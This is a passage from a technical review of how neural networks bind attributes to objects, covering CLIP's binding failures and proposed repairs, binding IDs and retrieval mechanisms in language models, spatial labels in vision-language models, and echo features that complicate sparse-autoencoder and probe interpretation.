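Each model had two encoders with about 20 million parameters, one for scenes of up to two objects and one for queries such as "red" or "red square". The inputs were lists of symbols, not images. The researchers trained each model on a fixed share of the possible objects and tested it on scenes containing only the others. To succeed, a model had to rank the objects in a scene above those formed by swapping their attributes.

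The models recognised attributes in new objects early on, but binding required training on a larger share of the possible objects. A model needed to train on about half of them when there were 400, but about 30 percent was typically enough when there were 2,500 or more. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30 to 40 percent. A single vector of 512 entries can therefore support both attribute recognition and binding, at least for two objects.

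The researchers credit coverage, but their training also differed from CLIP's by including objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers, which ordinary captions rarely provide. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done without those wrong answers. *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) also looks for the cause in the training data, after earlier work had focused on the training objective and the architecture.

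Unlike CLIP, the successful models followed a rule that small networks could learn to predict. Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas for it. The purely additive one fails, as described earlier, and the other two add products to it. One multiplies the attribute vectors within each object. The other, which worked best, multiplies the vectors for all four attributes in the scene:

$$\sum_{i,k} u_{k,c_{ik}} \;+\; v_{1,1,c_{11}} \odot v_{1,2,c_{12}} \odot v_{2,1,c_{21}} \odot v_{2,2,c_{22}}$$

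Here $c_{ik}$ is attribute $k$ of object $i$. The $v$ vectors depend on whether the object comes first or second in the list, so red has a different vector in the first object than in the second. The models therefore learned something like element-wise binding, but it differs from the usual method, which binds each object and sums the results.

Across about 500 models, those that this formula described well also generalised best to new objects. The formula recovered almost no objects from CLIP or DINOv2. The pattern held when the scene encoder received images of coloured squares with coloured borders, even with noise and overlap. These images are very simple, and the study did not include a model trained on natural images and captions with comparable coverage.

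### Repairs to CLIP

Most repairs are meant to improve CLIP without rebuilding it. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed in 2022, fine-tunes both encoders using captions whose words have been swapped as additional wrong answers. LABCLIP trains only its matrix, and this slightly lowers accuracy at classifying single objects.

*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares each word of the caption with the image patches, rather than comparing two summary vectors, and averages the word's similarity to the five closest patches. It also adjusts the word vectors. In "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", for example, it moves the vector for "cube" towards red and away from yellow, and adds the original vector for "cube" to that of "red". Plain addition is less of a problem here because a patch often contains only one object. The method requires no training, but it needs the vectors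 for every patch, so it loses some of the speed that makes embeddings attractive.

The table shows their comparison on ARO and on the attribute swaps in SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and plausible. Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on both.

| Method | Main change | ARO attributes (%) | SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| LABCLIP | a matrix for text vectors | 68.5 | 74.6 |
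| NegCLIP | fine-tuning on swapped captions | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| CE-CLIP | fine-tuning on altered captions | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| ABE-CLIP, using CLIP | word–patch comparison | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| FG-CLIP | training on image regions and phrases | 64.7 | 71.0 |
| ABE-CLIP, using FG-CLIP | both of these | 84.5 | 82.0 |

Word–patch comparison helps ordinary CLIP only a little, probably because CLIP was not trained to match individual patches to individual words, but it helps FG-CLIP a great deal. The gains may be slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues tuned the patch comparison's weight on the same benchmarks.

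*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares words with patches, but makes the words compete for them, so that a patch assigned to one word contributes less to the others. With ordinary CLIP, this raised accuracy from 61.6 to 63.5 percent on ARO's attributes and from 62.3 to 65.5 percent on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, though the SugarCrepe gain could be due to chance. The improvement on attributes doesn't seem to come from the assignment of patches to words. When the researchers replaced it with an uninformative assignment at test time, accuracy on ARO's attributes rose by 0.9 points.

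Other fixes change how the model is trained. *Object-centric binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* adds a module that connects the image to a graph of the objects and relations in the caption. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) uses no altered captions and reports its largest gains in attribute binding. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) reports better binding and less reliance on how likely a caption sounds. But *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls attribute binding a persistent bottleneck.

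Benchmark gains can also come from shortcuts. Song and colleagues found that a simple word–patch score improved SugarCrepe results by 1.8 points overall, more than BindCLIP did. The gain disappeared when they kept only caption pairs of equal length. Many of SugarCrepe's wrong captions contain an extra phrase, so choosing the shorter caption often gives the right answer.

Familiar combinations offer another shortcut. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* compares ARO's captions with COCO, a set of captioned photographs that NegCLIP and the LABCLIP in the table trained on. The correct captions contain combinations from COCO 79.8 percent of the time, and the swapped ones 41.8 percent. If these are shares of captions, always choosing the familiar one, and guessing when both or neither are familiar, would score

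$$50 + \frac{79.8 - 41.8}{2} = 69 \text{ percent}$$

without looking at the image. That is about what LABCLIP and NegCLIP achieve. It doesn't prove that they rely on familiarity, but their ARO scores can't rule it out. In a synthetic test that separated familiar from new combinations, accuracy fell steadily as more of the combinations were new, for all nine versions of CLIP in the study.

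## How language models keep track of what belongs to what

CLIP summarises a whole scene in one vector, whereas a transformer language model keeps a separate vector for every token and updates all of them at each layer. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention within each layer carries information from one token's vector to another's, while small feed-forward networks (MLPs) process what is already in a single vector.

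In "The square is red. The circle is blue", the words "red" and "blue" therefore never have to share a vector, but the model still has to record that "red" goes with "square". It can't match each color to the nearest shape, because "The square and the circle are red and blue respectively" describes the same pairing. It also can't store the pairing in its weights, as it does with the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because the pairing may be different in the next text.

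### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA-30B short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches one label, called a binding ID, to Alice and France and another to Bob and Thailand, and answers by finding the country whose ID matches Bob's. An ID contains no information about Alice or France and only marks them as, say, the first pair.

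To test this, they ran the model on another text with different people and countries. In the run about Alice and Bob, they then replaced the vectors for France with the vectors for the other text's first country. The model now placed Alice in the new country and left Bob where he was, as it should if these vectors contain both a country and the label "first pair".

Feng and Steinhardt also checked whether the model was simply matching words by position. The model encodes position by rotating query and key vectors, so they could make a token appear to be somewhere else without changing its contents. Swapping the apparent positions of the two countries barely changed the answers.

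The strictest test used vector arithmetic. Suppose the vector for country $a$ in pair $k$ is

$$f(a) + b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the binding ID. Averaging over many texts and subtracting the average for first countries from the average for second countries cancels the countries and leaves $b_2 - b_1$. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should exchange their IDs. The same method works for the people.

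| IDs exchanged | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person | The same, using random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| people | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

After the change, the model's accuracy was near 0 because it consistently gave the other person's city. If the change had only destroyed the IDs, the model would have had to guess between the two cities, and its accuracy would have been near 0.5. Exchanging the IDs of both the countries and the people made them match again, which restored the correct answers.

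The IDs also work across tasks. In a version with three people, the model was 88 percent accurate with IDs taken from the same task and 71 percent accurate with IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes. With random vectors it was 31 percent accurate, about the same as guessing.

Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in multiple-choice questions with options such as "A: Positive" and "C: Negative". The model Tulu-13B stored the letter and the option together in the vectors at the end of the option, without a separate ID. This is closer to a conjunctive code.

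### Why adding an ID works

The model adds binding IDs to the token vectors. This works because the model keeps the resulting vectors separate and compares them. If it pooled them all into one vector, the added IDs would no longer show which items belong together.

We can see this with the short vectors used earlier. Add the tag $t_1 = (4,0,1)$ to the members of one object and $t_2 = (0,3,2)$ to the members of the other. Instead of pooling the tagged vectors, take the inner product of the tagged square with each tagged colour, as a simple attention layer would:

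| Picture | Tagged square | With tagged red (6, 0, 2) | With tagged blue (0, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | (5, 1, 1) | 32 | 9 |
| red circle, blue square | (1, 4, 2) | 10 | 26 |

The square matches red in one picture and blue in the other. Expanding the inner product shows why:

$$\langle \text{square}+t_i,\ \text{red}+t_j\rangle = \langle \text{square},\text{red}\rangle + \langle \text{square},t_j\rangle + \langle t_i,\text{red}\rangle + \langle t_i,t_j\rangle$$

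Only the last term depends on both tags. It is 17 or 13 when they match and 2 when they don't. This product is the interaction that a plain sum lacks. The model attaches the tags by addition and multiplies them later, when attention compares two tokens.

In a trained model, the ID on a person is a different vector from the ID on the matching country. The query and key matrices in an attention layer could translate between them. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads compare the IDs, but they did not identify those heads.

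The original problem can return if two pairs have to share a token. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Since the models read from left to right, "food" is the first word at which they can record both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. If they only added up the preceding words in each sentence, "food" and "drinks" would both get Alice + Bob + prepares + consumes, which doesn't show who prepares what.

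Qwen3-32B barely did better than guessing on these sentences, and much larger open models made regular mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the vocabulary wasn't the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how these two models did it. They might form a separate code for each pair, or they might move one pair to the full stop. Models that reason in writing can also avoid the problem by restating the sentence as separate facts.

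### Position, words and pointers

In these short texts, an ID mostly reflects the order in which the pairs appear. This is consistent with the position test, because moving a token after it has received its ID doesn't change the ID. But an ordering scheme might not work as well for a long list.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

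- **Positional:** find the group's place in the list and take the answer from there.
- **Lexical:** look for the item bound to the word in the question.
- **Reflexive:** follow a pointer to the answer itself.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "tea" can include information about Tim, so a model asked what Tim loves can find "tea" by searching for that information. But "Tim" comes before "tea", so its vector can't include anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must first get a pointer to Tim from somewhere else, such as the vector for "tea".

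To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts. The original text was the list above, with the question "What does Tim love?" The second text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They took the vector at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the model's run on the original.

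The model should answer "jam" if the copied vector specifies the second group, "ale" if it specifies whatever goes with Ann, and "pie" if it points to pie.

When the list had 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but it explained only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the unexplained answers came from groups near the right position, so the positional signal seems to blur there. The other two mechanisms compensate. The lexical one matters most when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive one when it comes first.

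The evidence for the reflexive mechanism was incomplete, because copying the word "pie" would have the same effect as copying a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the answer in the second text to "cod", which did not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. The vector from the earlier layer apparently contained a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original text.

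They then built a formula that gives each possible answer a score. It adds a bell curve centred on the position to separate boosts for the lexical and reflexive answers. The formula's probabilities agreed with those of Gemma 2 2B at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. (The 0.95 measures how similar the probabilities are, not how often the model answers correctly.)

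The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two did all ten. When the researchers padded the list with filler sentences to about 10,000 tokens, the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. The researchers suggest this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

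An ID for each person isn't enough if a text gives several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vector for each city contained two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Plotting these numbers produced a grid, with Berlin in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

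Moving a city's vector away from its cell made the model less likely to answer with that city, while changes in random directions had little effect. Shifting the relation number by one made the model favour the answer for the next relation. However, the texts were artificial and introduced people and relations in a controlled order, so ordinary writing might produce a less regular grid.

### What makes these mechanisms emerge

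Language models develop binding IDs during training, without anyone designing them in. To find out what produces them, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens, with new pairings each time. With words in place of the tokens, a sequence might be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall".

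After training, the researchers swapped the IDs and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network switched to the other attribute. The flip rate was 100 percent when any token could be an entity or an attribute in training, but only 44 percent when every token always had the same role. It was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100 percent with all larger vocabularies.

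Varied data seems to help because it makes shortcuts less useful. Li and Webb saw this more clearly in another task, where the network had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. When each token always had the same role in training, the flip rate was close to zero, even though the network did well on ordinary test questions. Reversing the tokens' roles exposed the shortcut in networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, which failed, while networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. Some networks with small vocabularies eventually developed the symbolic mechanism, but only long after they had learned to solve the task.

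Surprisingly, an MLP with no attention also had a flip rate of 100 percent on the binding task. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture.

This result is consistent with the argument that pooled tags fail. The MLP received all the token vectors side by side, so each position had its own slot, and the nonlinear layers could supply the interaction. The experiment shows that attention isn't the only way to do this, but it didn't test a network that adds up all the token vectors at the start, and varied data could not help such a network.

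The result is similar to Uselis and colleagues' finding that embedding models bind new objects only after training on enough combinations. Both studies used small models and very simple data, so how much training diversity a large language model needs is still unknown.

### Objects in images

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model. Many give the language model a separate vector for each part of the image. Like DINOv2's patch vectors, these can preserve far more of the pairings between features and objects than a single summary vector does.

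Vision-language models also seem to use something like binding IDs. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that they use locations in the image as labels, regardless of what is at each location.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the source of these labels. They showed a model three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They then replaced the vector at the last token with the one from a run with different colours and a different question.

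In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying from layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour at the other question's location, but in the original image. Copying from later layers made it name the colour from the other image. The model therefore finds the location first and then the colour.

The location information came mainly from the image encoder. The language model also built its own version, which mattered more when the researchers degraded or removed the encoder's. Small linear probes could read an object's place in the order even from the background around it. On photographs, strengthening this signal across the whole image corrected 55 percent of the models' wrong answers in the best case, which suggests that too weak a signal caused many of the errors.

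Models also make binding errors when objects share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) links these errors to interference in attention between the objects. It studies models that point to objects one at a time by writing each object's coordinates. This serial process resembles the one in Treisman's theory of human attention.

### Echo features

Binding also affects attempts to understand a network by listing its features. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas argued in 2024 that binding could produce several entries for the same concept and hide other information altogether.

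Suppose a layer gives each token some information about the previous one, using a matrix to keep the two apart:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If $v$ is the vector for toxic content, it now appears as $v$ when the current token is toxic and as $Av$ when the previous one is. For a random orthogonal $A$, the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the autoencoder would probably list them as unrelated features. A list of $m$ concepts becomes $2m$ features, and each further role adds another $m$. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

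Echoes could mislead someone trying to control a model, because the best vector for predicting what the model will do may be a poor one for changing it. For example, a probe trained on a harmless word at the end of a toxic prompt might learn $Av$ and detect toxicity very well. But if the model's next word depends mainly on $v$, removing $Av$ would have little effect.

This was speculative in 2024, but Bogdan and Lindsey have since found good evidence for it. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters with traits such as patience or bravery. Their probe, which could learn several sets of vectors for the same traits, learned one set for the character the text was currently describing and another for the previous character. The two sets had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" are largely separate features.

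A probe can also read information from tokens where changing it barely affects the model's answer to a given question. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read Alice's height from Bob's tokens. But when the model had to say whether anyone was tall, changing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, while changing Alice's own tokens affected the answer. Changing the copy on Bob's tokens did affect the model's answers about who came after Alice and about whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

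The details don't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which $A$ is a rotation. A rotation would keep the similarity between any two traits the same in both sets of vectors, but the correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.34. Noise in the probes could explain some of the mismatch. A more general matrix could still connect the two sets of vectors, but with just 15 traits, some matrix would almost certainly fit whether or not the model used it. A convincing test would need to fit the matrix on some traits and use it to predict the echoes of others.

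There are further signs of duplication:

- Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other speaker's.
- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that attention heads carrying information from the previous token write largely to different subspaces. A concept could therefore have several echoes even for a single role.
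- *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) derives a similar result for an idealised transformer. After two attention heads, one token's vector is a sum of eight terms, which the heads have rotated into separate subspaces.

Wattenberg and Viégas also worried that lists of features would miss relations. If a model binds vectors by multiplying them, $m$ concepts can produce $m^2$ pairs, many of which may be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. A binding ID only has to differ from the other IDs in the same text, so it could be an effectively random vector each time, and the autoencoder would have no consistent pattern to learn.

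The IDs researchers have found are more regular than this. Feng and Steinhardt estimated them by averaging over hundreds of texts, which would not work if the IDs were random each time. The grid that Dai and colleagues found is also regular enough to help monitor a model. They tested it on texts that describe, for example, a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then say that the person in Canada is female. From the vector for "female", they identified the right person about 95 percent of the time, whether or not the answer fitted a gender stereotype.

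But they found the grid by giving their method labels for the person and relation each word belonged to. These experiments don't show that an autoencoder, which gets no such labels, would also find it. Even with a complete list of the features in each token's vector, we would still have to compare tokens to see which IDs match and read the pairings.
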